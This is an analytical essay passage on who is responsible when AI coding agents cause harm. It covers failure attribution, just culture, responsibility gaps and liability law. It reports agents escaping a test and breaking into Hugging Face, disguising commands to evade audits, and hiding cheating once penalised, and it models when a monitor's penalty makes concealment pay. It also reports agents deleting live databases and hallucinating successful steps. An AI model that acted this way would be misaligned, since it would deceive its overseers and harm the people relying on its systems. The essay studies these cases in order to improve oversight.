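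The two definitions can select different steps in the same log. In one run that both projects annotated, Who&When marks an error that the coordinating agent recovered from by handing the job to another agent. The task failed for good only later, when the coordinating agent made up a file path.

Experts disagree even more without a shared standard. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experienced engineers marked every step they judged to have contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three engineers, and 56.1% were marked by only one. The engineers disagreed partly about the right approach, such as whether the agents should have searched the web before writing code. The *AgentRx* annotators, who followed common written guidelines, agreed closely. Their task was different,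 but the contrast suggests that much of their agreement came from settling beforehand what counts as a failure.

Language models that judge logs can be biased. Du and Chen gave them simulated accidents in which nobody was at fault, and the models named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none". Those judges used an older open model, so current models may do better. *Verifying the Verifiers*, which separated agents' mistakes from badly designed tasks, reports the opposite bias. Weaker judges tended to blame the task and defend the agent with plausible arguments. A company that automates this work should first test its judge on cases with known answers, including some where no one was at fault.

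### Why the decisive step is not the root cause

An attribution tool can choose only from the steps in the log. At the ticket company, it would probably select the delete command, since correcting that step would have saved the orders. The log doesn't show the earlier decision to grant broad permissions or the failure to conduct a review. Automatic attribution therefore favors the actor view regardless of the facts, because the agent produced most of the entries.

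Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the logs in the Who&When benchmark, an agent with a checking or coordinating role stayed silent through the decisive error. The benchmark does not label that agent as responsible. For a root-cause analysis, the silence may matter more than the error, because a working check would catch other errors too.

Even within the log, the step where a fix would rescue the task may not be where the error began. *SIRCA* (2026) notes that methods that look only at a step's effect on the final outcome struggle to tell the origin of an error from the steps that pass it on. In the film example, correcting the final count would have fixed the answer without correcting the oversight. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which scores a diagnosis by whether acting on it changes the outcome, likewise warns that an effective place to intervene may not be the earliest cause. In one case, the *AgentRx*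 judge attributed the failure to a safety filter that had blocked an agent at step 51, but the coordinating agent had caused the problem earlier by hallucinating a successful download and planning around it.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell from reading a finished log whether a feature caused the failure or merely accompanied it. They cite a study of 150 logs in which failures to verify work were also frequent in successful runs. Perrow made the same complaint about accident investigators. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who blames something in an agent's history to test the claim, normally by resampling the agent in a restored copy of the system.

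They also show that the restored system may not match the original. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and ran a fixed script from each. The restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Five restored copies of each state always agreed, so comparing the copies would not have revealed the problem. The mismatches occurred because the saved files omitted the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that too, every restored run matched the original.

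The experiment used no language model, and the differences never changed the final score, so it does not show how often faulty restoration would mislead an investigator. It does suggest a simple precaution, which is to replay the unedited incident and check the result against the original record before editing anything.

### Norms and alternatives

Investigators who agree on the model of an incident and on the alternatives can calculate the same scores and check one another's work. They still need norms to decide which failures to act belong in the model and which actions count as errors.

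Du and Chen measured how much findings of culpability depend on these norms. Their system reports separately whether each participant breached a duty and whether its conduct contributed to the harm. When they kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. At the ticket company, an agent that deletes a database with 40 open connections breaches the rule "never delete a database in use" but complies with the rule "delete every database whose name contains 'test'". If the company had given the agent only the second rule, a finding that it erred rests on a standard someone chose after the loss.

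People also bring unstated assumptions to these judgments. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked participants to judge chains of events that ended in harm. Participants assigned more causal responsibility to the AI when it chose the means itself, and more to the human when the human had set both the goal and the means. But when a human and an AI swapped roles and took the same actions, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause. Mentioning the developer reduced the responsibility they assigned to the user but not to the AI. An incident report that mentions the company that built an agent could therefore lead readers to assign less responsibility to the engineer who used it.

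Investigators can limit such effects by writing down each comparison, and the decision it should inform, before they calculate anything. The ticket company's platform team would compare the broad permissions with narrower ones, its managers would compare the agent with an engineer, and the developer would compare the model with a retrained version. Each comparison might show that its change would have saved the orders, and none of these findings would weaken the others. Which change the company should make first depends on how much each would cost, how soon it could be in place, and how many other incidents it would prevent.

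## Whether just culture should apply to agents

An organization that knows which changes would have prevented a loss still has to decide how to treat whoever was involved. Aviation and health care use an approach called just culture, which protects people who make honest mistakes but does not tolerate gross negligence. Just culture is meant to encourage candid reports, spare people unfair punishment and deter recklessness. An AI agent has no career to lose, so none of these purposes carries over automatically.

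### Fairness, deterrence and candor

Fairness is the part of just culture that carries over least to agents. The EU definition protects people whose conduct was in line with their experience and training, which helps separate honest mistakes from misconduct. A model's actions all come from its training and its inputs, so the same definition would excuse anything it did. A finding that the agent acted as trained gives the developer a reason to change the training.

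The other half of the definition, which covers gross negligence, willful violations and destructive acts, is no easier to apply to AI agents. Kirwan (2024) points out in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* that all three terms imply intent and a sense of right and wrong, and asks whether any of them could apply to AI. Anthropic described its models as reckless after the 2026 break-ins, but it meant a tendency that researchers can measure without deciding whether the model knew it was doing wrong.

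Deterrence requires someone who expects a penalty and holds back because of it. An agent that expects to be checked may try to hide its actions instead. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. The agents wrongly believed that the test's scorer would audit their transcripts, and they looked for ways to doctor the record. They disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that outside investigators examined, although OpenAI reported that no attempt it saw had affected the logs its monitors read.

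Candor is the part of just culture with the closest counterpart in agents, because a deployer depends on an agent to say when it has failed. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle, rewarding it only for correct answers. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In another test, tiny differences in how the computer rounded numbers during training moved that share from 19% to 85%.

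This variation came from chance, not fear, because the reward did not depend on whether the model admitted failure. Feng and colleagues found the same with a neutral phrase, "Thanks for the question", which some models dropped entirely and others used 90% of the time. When the researchers trained models to use the phrase only after a particular marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Developers who want candid agents therefore need to train for candor and measure it again in every new version. The size of the effect in commercial agents is uncertain, because the main experiments used small models and accuracy also varied more in larger ones.

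### When a penalty teaches concealment

The closest machine parallel to a blame culture is a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues. They penalized a model for detected cheating, and it kept cheating but stopped revealing its intent. Hochberg uses a simple mathematical model to work out when a penalty will have this effect.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point whenever a task appears finished. Cheating costs it 0.05 points, and hiding the cheating costs another 0.05. A monitor catches 98% of open cheating but only 40% of hidden cheating, and an agent that is caught loses its point. If the task is impossible to do honestly, the average results are as follows:

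- Open cheating loses 0.03 points.
- Hidden cheating earns 0.50 points.
- Giving up earns nothing.

Training will therefore favor hidden cheating. To make giving up the better choice, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of it.

The same penalty can restore honest work on tasks the agent expects to solve. If honest work on a solvable task earns a net 0.70 points, hiding yields more only when the agent thinks the task has more than about a 29% chance of being impossible. Hochberg's model thus predicts concealment where agents are unsure of success. In the July incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their shared message board.

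A harsher penalty makes hidden cheating more attractive relative to open cheating, but a large enough fine can make both unprofitable. In the example, an extra fine of more than 1.25 points would be enough, provided the monitor never flagged honest work. A developer could not calculate that figure from the monitor's alerts, because they do not show how much hidden cheating the monitor misses.

Hochberg prefers to fix the flaw that rewards cheating, so that an agent gains nothing by cheating whether or not anyone notices. Developers can also reward an agent for reporting that a task is impossible, and check a sample of the reports. In the example, the reward would have to exceed 0.50 points. In simulations with a single neural network, honest reporting often failed to replace hidden cheating unless the reward for reporting came before the penalty.

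OpenAI has adopted parts of this approach. It is expanding its automated graders so that they reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. When its misalignment monitors flag a training sample, OpenAI leaves the sample's reward unchanged, because a penalty might teach the model to hide misaligned behavior. Aviation separates safety investigation from punishment for a similar reason.

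Penalties may not always backfire. Hochberg reanalyzed 266 published training runs from experiments in which researchers penalized coding models whenever a probe, a tool that reads a model's internal activity, found signs of deception. Some models wrote code that passed the test they could see but failed hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates exceeded 30 percentage points in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, but in only 13 of 90 with the heaviest penalty. However, a low deception score did not reliably indicate a small gap. Of the 119 runs with low scores, 75 had gaps of more than 10 points.

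The parallel with a blame culture holds in that the penalty depends on detection and hiding is possible, but it fails in other respects. A nurse who conceals a medication error foresees the consequences that reporting it might have, while a model need not foresee anything, because training makes whatever escaped the penalty more common. The nurse also gained nothing from the error, whereas the model in the experiment was cheating for a reward, which is closer to the willful violations that just culture does not protect. The experiment is therefore weak support for forgiving honest mistakes. It better supports warning developers not to use the same monitor both to train a model and to judge whether the training worked.

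Most deployers face less of this problem, because narrowing an agent's permissions or withdrawing the agent does not change the model's parameters, so the model learns nothing from it. Hochberg adds that choosing which version of a model to release is also a form of selection. By the same reasoning, a customer who keeps the agent that sets off the fewest alerts could end up with the one best at avoiding them.

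### The debate in aviation

Aviation specialists have discussed just culture and AI mainly out of concern for the people who work with AI. Baumgartner and Malakis, both air traffic controllers, give two reasons for revising the concept. A controller may receive a strange suggestion from a digital assistant whose reasoning nobody can follow, which blurs the line between negligence and an honest mistake. The definition also makes training a standard for judging conduct, and controllers had no formal training in machine learning when the two wrote in 2023. They argue that controllers without this training will be hard to blame, so the burden shifts to the organization.

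In *Artificial Intelligence and the Just Culture Principle*, Franchina (2023), a professor of transport law, would leave the principle as it is and count AI as "a player in the playbook". The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because he also thinks it unfair to place all the responsibility on the human who oversees the machine. He proposes a sliding scale of liability, in which courts would keep the traditional tests of intent and causation when people supervise an AI system or can see how it works, and adapt those tests when the system acts autonomously or its workings are opaque.

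Coding agents are hard to place on that scale because an opaque agent can still have a supervisor. If clicking "approve" counts as supervision, the traditional tests would apply to a person who may have understood very little of what the agent was doing.

Kirwan describes the supervisor's position as a double bind. A pilot can expect blame after an accident for either rejecting an AI system's good advice or following its bad advice. He fears that professionals will protect themselves by agreeing with the machine whenever they are unsure, and by reporting less openly. A pilot who writes "I considered the AI's advice but relied on my own experience" might later have to defend that sentence in court.

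Kirwan and two other specialists reviewed a 48-question survey of safety culture and judged how an AI assistant might change the answers. They expected a high impact on just culture and reporting, and a low impact on management's commitment to safety. Kirwan calls the results speculative, since they rest on three people's views of systems that did not yet exist.

The specialists also thought an assistant might make reporting easier by recording the details of an event for a person to explain. Kirwan hopes it could also serve as a "living black box" that reproduces the thinking behind its decisions. That is too optimistic for current agents, whose explanations after the event are weak evidence of why they acted. He also warns that assistants must not become "snitches". The two aims conflict because the same detailed record that helps investigators can expose staff.

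The definition has not changed. *Retributive vs. Restorative Just Culture* (ICAO/IFATCA, 2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 safety workshop, repeats it without mentioning AI. IFATCA is the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations.

### When approving without reading is reckless

Many organizations rely on a person to approve an agent's riskier actions. When that person lets a harmful action through, investigators can use the usual three categories, which are human error, at-risk behavior and recklessness, but they need to know what the approver's work was like.

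*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who handled 300 of an agent's proposals a day. Over eight hours without a break, that leaves 96 seconds for each. The book treats such approvals as evidence that the oversight design failed. So a reviewer's signature doesn't prove that the reviewer had a real chance to stop the action.

Developers who use coding agents face similar conditions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, typically to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs any code hidden in that script.

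People also approve harmful requests that they could refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people without professional software backgrounds could protect themselves by writing rules in advance. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that those who wrote their own rules blocked less overreach than those who approved each action or relied on an automated reviewer, and that people had explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred.

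Yan's result counts in an approver's favor under the substitution test, because many ordinary people would also have approved the action. But a common shortcut can still be dangerous. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that their scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure, the task's importance and the action's consequences. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of what users want, since it may reflect fatigue. Investigators should be equally careful about treating repeated approval as consent to a risk.

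The table applies the usual classes to some common cases.

| What the approver did | Likely class | Main repair |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request, which did not show that it would delete files | Human error | Show the effect of a command as well as its text |
| Stopped reading after hundreds of harmless requests | At-risk behavior | Send fewer requests, and coach the approver |
| Turned off approval, wrongly told that the agent could reach only test systems | Human error | Correct the permissions and the information given to staff |
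| Turned off approval to save time, knowing that the agent could change live data | At-risk behavior, or recklessness if the danger was obvious | Require approval for destructive actions, and consider discipline |
| Knew that a request would delete customers' data, had time to check, and approved it unread | Recklessness | Consider discipline, and add a second safeguard |

Training can move a case from one row to another. An employer that never explained what an agent's commands do has little basis for blaming an employee who failed to recognize a dangerous one. But a short course does not give employees enough time to read 300 proposals, so an employer should not be able to shift the fault to them by training them for an impossible job.

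Even a trained reviewer with time to read may be unable to refuse a request. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. Besides time and expertise, reviewers need evidence, authority and the organization's protection. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that managers cannot install a safety culture the way they would install an operating system, and that a safety culture permits a junior operator to overrule a senior one when safety requires it. An investigator could ask how often reviewers had refused requests, and what happened to those who did.

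Individual approvers also have limited control over the choices they are given. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often give users only two options: answer many prompts, or hand the decision to an automated reviewer they barely control. Salerno and colleagues recommend making consequential actions easier to review and showing whether an action is reversible. With those changes, approving a permanent deletion without reading the prompt would be much harder to excuse.

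### Restorative just culture

All of this sorting belongs to what Sidney Dekker and others call retributive just culture, in which managers ask which rule someone broke, how badly, and what that person deserves. Under the restorative version, they ask who was hurt, what those people need, and who is obliged to meet those needs. The ICAO/IFATCA slides, which draw on Dekker's work, distinguish the first victims, such as patients or passengers, from the "second victim", the practitioner who feels responsible for the harm. The slides also emphasize that people who are not blamed are still accountable. Those involved are expected to give an honest account and help repair the harm.

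This version suits incidents involving agents because nobody has to decide whether the agent was culpable. In the PocketOS case, the first victims included the car-rental companies and their customers, who needed the data restored and help in the meantime. The agent's apology met neither need, but Railway and Crane could meet both, and Anysphere could explain why Cursor's protections had not worked.

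Restorative just culture also has gaps. The people affected may never meet the developer, which may have thousands of other customers and no contract with them. A conversation about needs may not stop a manager who knowingly gives agents dangerous access, although according to the slides, retribution can be part of restoration. The slides state that there is no evidence that the retributive version increases reporting, but they include no comparative evidence for the restorative version.

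In *Moving Beyond the Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Ivaldi, Bracco and Scala treat reporting, support after accidents, sanctions, investigation and improvement as separate functions, and observe that a company can be just in some and punitive in others. An airline, for example, may investigate the whole system but then only retrain its pilots. A company that uses agents could likewise apply just culture only in part. It could investigate an agent's decisions without blame and reserve support and sanctions for people, but still fail to fix the problems it finds.

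### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety employees Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. The dispute over their dismissal is partly about how candid employees may be with outside evaluators.

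OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said each had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. That wording leaves open whether contact with METR was part of the complaint. OpenAI has not published the specific violations.

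The three give different accounts of what the company told them. Korbak says he was told verbally, without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni says the company told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. METR declined to comment.

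Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. By their account, she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Just culture is meant to protect people who report honest errors, so it would protect Wang if this account is complete, but not if she repeatedly read messages she knew were off limits.

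The letter also says that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while the work went on, and that employees are now left guessing what is allowed. A company can legitimately keep secrets from an evaluator, and a safety researcher who knowingly breaks a clear rule has no special immunity. But to apply the substitution test, investigators need a specific act and a rule that applied at the time. They could then ask whether a careful colleague in Korbak's job would have sent METR the same information. Outsiders cannot apply the test because they have neither the messages nor the rule.

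The three say that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, and there is little public evidence of a wider effect. Still, employees can become cautious without knowing who was right, because an unexplained dismissal gives them little idea of what is safe to say. OpenAI wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". It also wrote that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, one of which was to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. Publishing such rules would let METR's next contact at OpenAI know what they may share, though it would not settle the dispute over the dismissals.

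## Who is accountable when no person chose the harmful act

Just culture helps investigators judge a person who approved a deletion without reading it or gave an agent too much access, but in some incidents they may find no such person. Suppose the ticket company had tested its agent, limited its access with reasonable care and given its reviewers enough time, and the agent still found a way to delete the live orders. Customers would want someone to explain the loss and pay for it. Philosophers call it a "responsibility gap" when nobody seems to meet the usual conditions of responsibility for a harm, and they disagree about whether such gaps exist.

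### The argument for a gap

The term "responsibility gap" dates from Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which asked who is responsible for what learning machines do. People ordinarily divide responsibility for a product according to what its maker led them to expect. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias argued that this rule fails when a machine changes its own behavior. He imagined an elevator that learns a building's traffic by trial and error and one day strands an executive for half an hour, which costs the business a lot of money. Nobody in the building gave a wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay because the elevator had changed its own program since leaving the factory.

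Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, imagined an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing malfunctions, and the aircraft has reasons for the attack, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. Sparrow asked whether anyone could fairly stand trial for it. Together, the two papers support the following argument:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they could foresee it and had control over what caused it.
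2. The people who build a learning machine cannot foresee or control everything it does, because its behavior also depends on its experience and surroundings.
3. The people who deploy it do not control its choices either, because their orders influence those choices without determining them.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because responsibility implies that punishment could be appropriate, and nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
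5. Therefore, some harms have no responsible person.

Matthias and Sparrow drew different lessons from this. Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines and would have to adapt its laws and moral practices. Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because in a just war someone must be able to answer for each death. He compared these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for a commander to control but too young to be responsible for what they do.

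Matthias's elevator is an imperfect analogy for today's AI agents, because a model's parameters usually stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. But developers cannot predict a model's behavior from its parameters, and agents encounter situations that nobody tested. The second premise therefore still holds in a weaker form.

The first premise is more doubtful, because "foresee" can mean foreseeing a particular act or a kind of harm. Nobody at the ticket company could have predicted which database its agent would delete, or when, but managers could have known that agents sometimes delete live ones. Matthias dismisses such knowledge in a footnote, where he writes that even if 97% of elevators work almost perfectly, that is no guarantee against errors and so does not help settle who is responsible. But managers need such figures to decide whether to use a machine at all. If they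 know that an agent deletes live databases in 30% of certain situations and still choose to give it access, that choice was within their control.

Sparrow considers a similar reply about artillery. An officer who orders a barrage accepts the risk that some shells will miss, and remains responsible when they do. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets. But the person who gave a machine the opportunity to choose may still be responsible, and Sparrow concedes in a note that other people can share responsibility for the circumstances in which an agent acts. In an organization, those circumstances include most of what matters, such as the agent's task, its access and the checks on it.

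*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents and says the gap arises because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over them. That standard is too strict, since no employer has complete control over an employee.

Sparrow also argues that if a manufacturer has disclosed that its weapon may attack the wrong target, responsibility passes to whoever deploys it. AI developers could make the same argument, since they routinely warn customers that agents make mistakes. But customers can't learn from a general warning what the developer knows about a particular model. A deployer can reasonably take on a risk only if the developer has described it well enough for the deployer to guard against it.

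### Machines under supervision

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) accepts that some machines act as agents but denies that they act independently. He imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would step in if necessary. Nyholm holds the adult responsible. Similarly, an automated car pursues goals people gave it, under rules people wrote, and people can stop it or update its software. For Nyholm, the difficult question is which of these people bears the most responsibility.

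Nyholm compares two crashes from 2016. When a Google test car hit a bus, Google accepted some of the responsibility. When a Tesla in autopilot mode hit a truck, killing the man inside the car, Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm argues that the driver is mainly responsible if they are actively supervising the car, but that the engineers are mainly responsible if they monitor its performance and keep adjusting it.

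To find who is responsible, Nyholm would ask who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands roughly how it works. In the PocketOS case, the answers include several companies. PocketOS set the task. Anysphere and Anthropic shaped how the agent carried it out. Railway ran the system that accepted the deletion. Nobody could stop the deletion itself, which was a single request that took nine seconds. Nyholm doesn't explain how to weigh these answers against each other.

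Nyholm's argument also depends on real supervision. The reviewer who had 96 seconds for each proposal was nominally a supervisor but had little chance to supervise. Agents must also accept supervision, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) warns that they do not reliably behave as if they were accountable to their owners, even though people around them usually assume the owner is responsible. Nyholm allows that a genuine gap in responsibility could appear if people lost control of a machine completely. Even then, someone would usually have decided to build and run it, as OpenAI did with the agents that escaped from its test in July 2026.

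Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command solves Sparrow's problem of who is responsible for an autonomous weapon's actions, because it gives militaries a way to share responsibility. A company also has a chain of command, but it doesn't extend to other companies. PocketOS, Anysphere, Anthropic and Railway have no common superior who could order them to settle who should have prevented the deletion, so they would need contracts, regulators or courts.

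### Four gaps instead of one

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "responsibility", which covers several demands. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates four of them. The examples in the last column apply the paper's distinctions to AI agents.

| Form of responsibility | What it requires | How an agent could leave a gap |
|---|---|---|
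| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame because of what they intended, knew or controlled | The developer, the deployer and the engineer each have a fair excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | An engineer cannot explain to customers why the agent deleted their orders |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that explain their decisions to citizens | A government office relies on a private company's agent that outsiders cannot examine |
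| Active responsibility | People who recognize a duty to prevent harm and are able to fulfil it | Managers look only at the time the agent saves |

Matthias and Sparrow are concerned with culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and corporations created gaps in culpability long before machines could learn, because many people each contributed a little to the harm. AI adds more participants and makes the result harder to predict or explain.

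Different responsibility gaps need different remedies. Better records can help people explain an incident, and Du and Chen designed their auditing system to supply the evidence needed to settle culpability and public accountability. But even a perfect record made after a deletion cannot close the gap in active responsibility, which requires someone to have cared about the risk beforehand.

Other philosophers accept that culpability gaps exist but do not think they matter much. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute the most careful version of this view to Simpson and Müller. Bridges sometimes collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if designers made failures as rare as technically feasible and kept the risk to each individual low. Matthias himself allows for blameless accidents.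 He writes that if a technician on Earth loses a remotely driven Mars rover in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes an answer to the disputed question of how much care is reasonable. An organization deploying an agent has much less guidance than engineers building a bridge, who have long-established standards. If developers set the standard themselves, they may sincerely conclude that they did all anyone could expect. Courts have become less willing to let doctors define medical negligence themselves, because professional opinion can be biased or too conservative.

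This reply is convincing when applied to current AI agents. A blameless accident is possible, but an investigator should conclude that one occurred only after comparing the organization's precautions with what it knew and what others were already doing. Railway, for instance, already delayed deletions made through its website, so it could hardly have argued that current technology didn't allow such a delay.

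### When blame falls on the nearest person

In practice, people often find someone to blame quickly. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator who takes the blame to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

Her main aviation example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measured the plane's airspeed. The autopilot could not work without that information, so it handed control to the pilots, and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The controls did not let either junior pilot feel what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back.

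The stall warning added to the confusion. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action seemed to cause the alarm. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

French investigators attributed the accident to a combination of equipment, feedback, training, communication and the crew's responses. American news reports focused on the pilots. Some mentioned only later in the story that Airbus already knew about icing in these tubes and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

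Elish argues that regulators had set up the roles so that the pilots would carry the blame. Under the certification rules, an autopilot was working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot on flight 447 handed over as designed, so under those rules only the pilots could have failed. They had enough information and height to recover, and Elish does not claim that they performed well. But they had much less practice at flying by hand because the autopilot normally did it.

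Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, software errors in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians' only sign of a problem had also been patients' reports of pain. By contrast, an engineer whose coding agent deletes a live system may face questions within minutes, with a log that shows the engineer's name. Amazon's finding of "user error" after the Kiro outage carried the risk of wrongly blaming the operator, whether or not the finding was accurate.

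*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes making each component in the chain responsible for what it accepts from the one before. The software that coordinates the agent must reject bad advice from the model and false results from tools, and must protect the user from harm. But the user has final responsibility for choosing to use the whole chain. That is reasonable for a company that can test the chain, but not for an employee whose manager chose it.

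### The Uber test car in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car operating in autonomous mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Uber's software failed to recognize Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car's built-in Volvo emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against Vasquez were possible.

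In November 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board, the US government's accident investigator, concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works, as contributing factors. The board traced all three to a poor safety culture at Uber. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

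In March 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The case fits Elish's account only in part. Vasquez had one main task and could have put the phone down, so she was not simply a scapegoat. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, would probably call her conduct weak automation bias, in which a person relies on a system's signals, or the absence of them, without checking evidence that is easy to see. They think this plausibly amounts to negligence, and they distinguish it from strong automation bias, in which the person knows of the contrary evidence but follows the system anyway.

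Vasquez could not have restored the Volvo's emergency braking or changed how Uber supervised its operators. The board's report covered both her conduct and Uber's, but labeling hers the "probable cause" and Uber's "contributing" made her failure look more fundamental than the causal facts alone could show. Either better braking software or an attentive operator might have saved Herzberg. A company that relies on people to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours can predict that some of them will stop watching.

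Experiments suggest that the public leans the same way. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to divide the blame for imagined crashes in which a car under the shared control of two drivers killed a pedestrian. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine had both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. Similarly, Carro and Lagnado found in 2026 that people judge a human to be more of a cause than an AI taking the same actions. Both experiments used invented cases, so they are weak evidence of how a jury would decide after weeks of testimony, but they suggest that investigators should not rely on a first impression that the human was mainly at fault.

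When a car has no human driver, the company is the obvious party to hold accountable. In *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, Lansing (2026) describes how California's motor vehicle department ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways in November 2026 after a series of traffic violations. Waymo then also withdrew its cars from highways in its other markets. The department could act without first deciding whether any individual was to blame.

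### How the law assigns liability

Civil courts can make a company pay for what its software did without settling why the software did it. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterward. The airline refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before flying. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes the tribunal as holding that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from "a static page or a chatbot".

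The tribunal could decide the case without knowing why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, but Air Canada's engineers needed to know why to choose the right repair, which might have been to correct a document, change the software or remove the chatbot. The case also involved bad information rather than an action, and this tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

California has a similar statute. AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, such a defendant may not argue in defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The committee knew of no defendant who had won with that argument, so the bill was meant to rule it out in advance. As of early December 2026, no published ruling appears to have applied the law.

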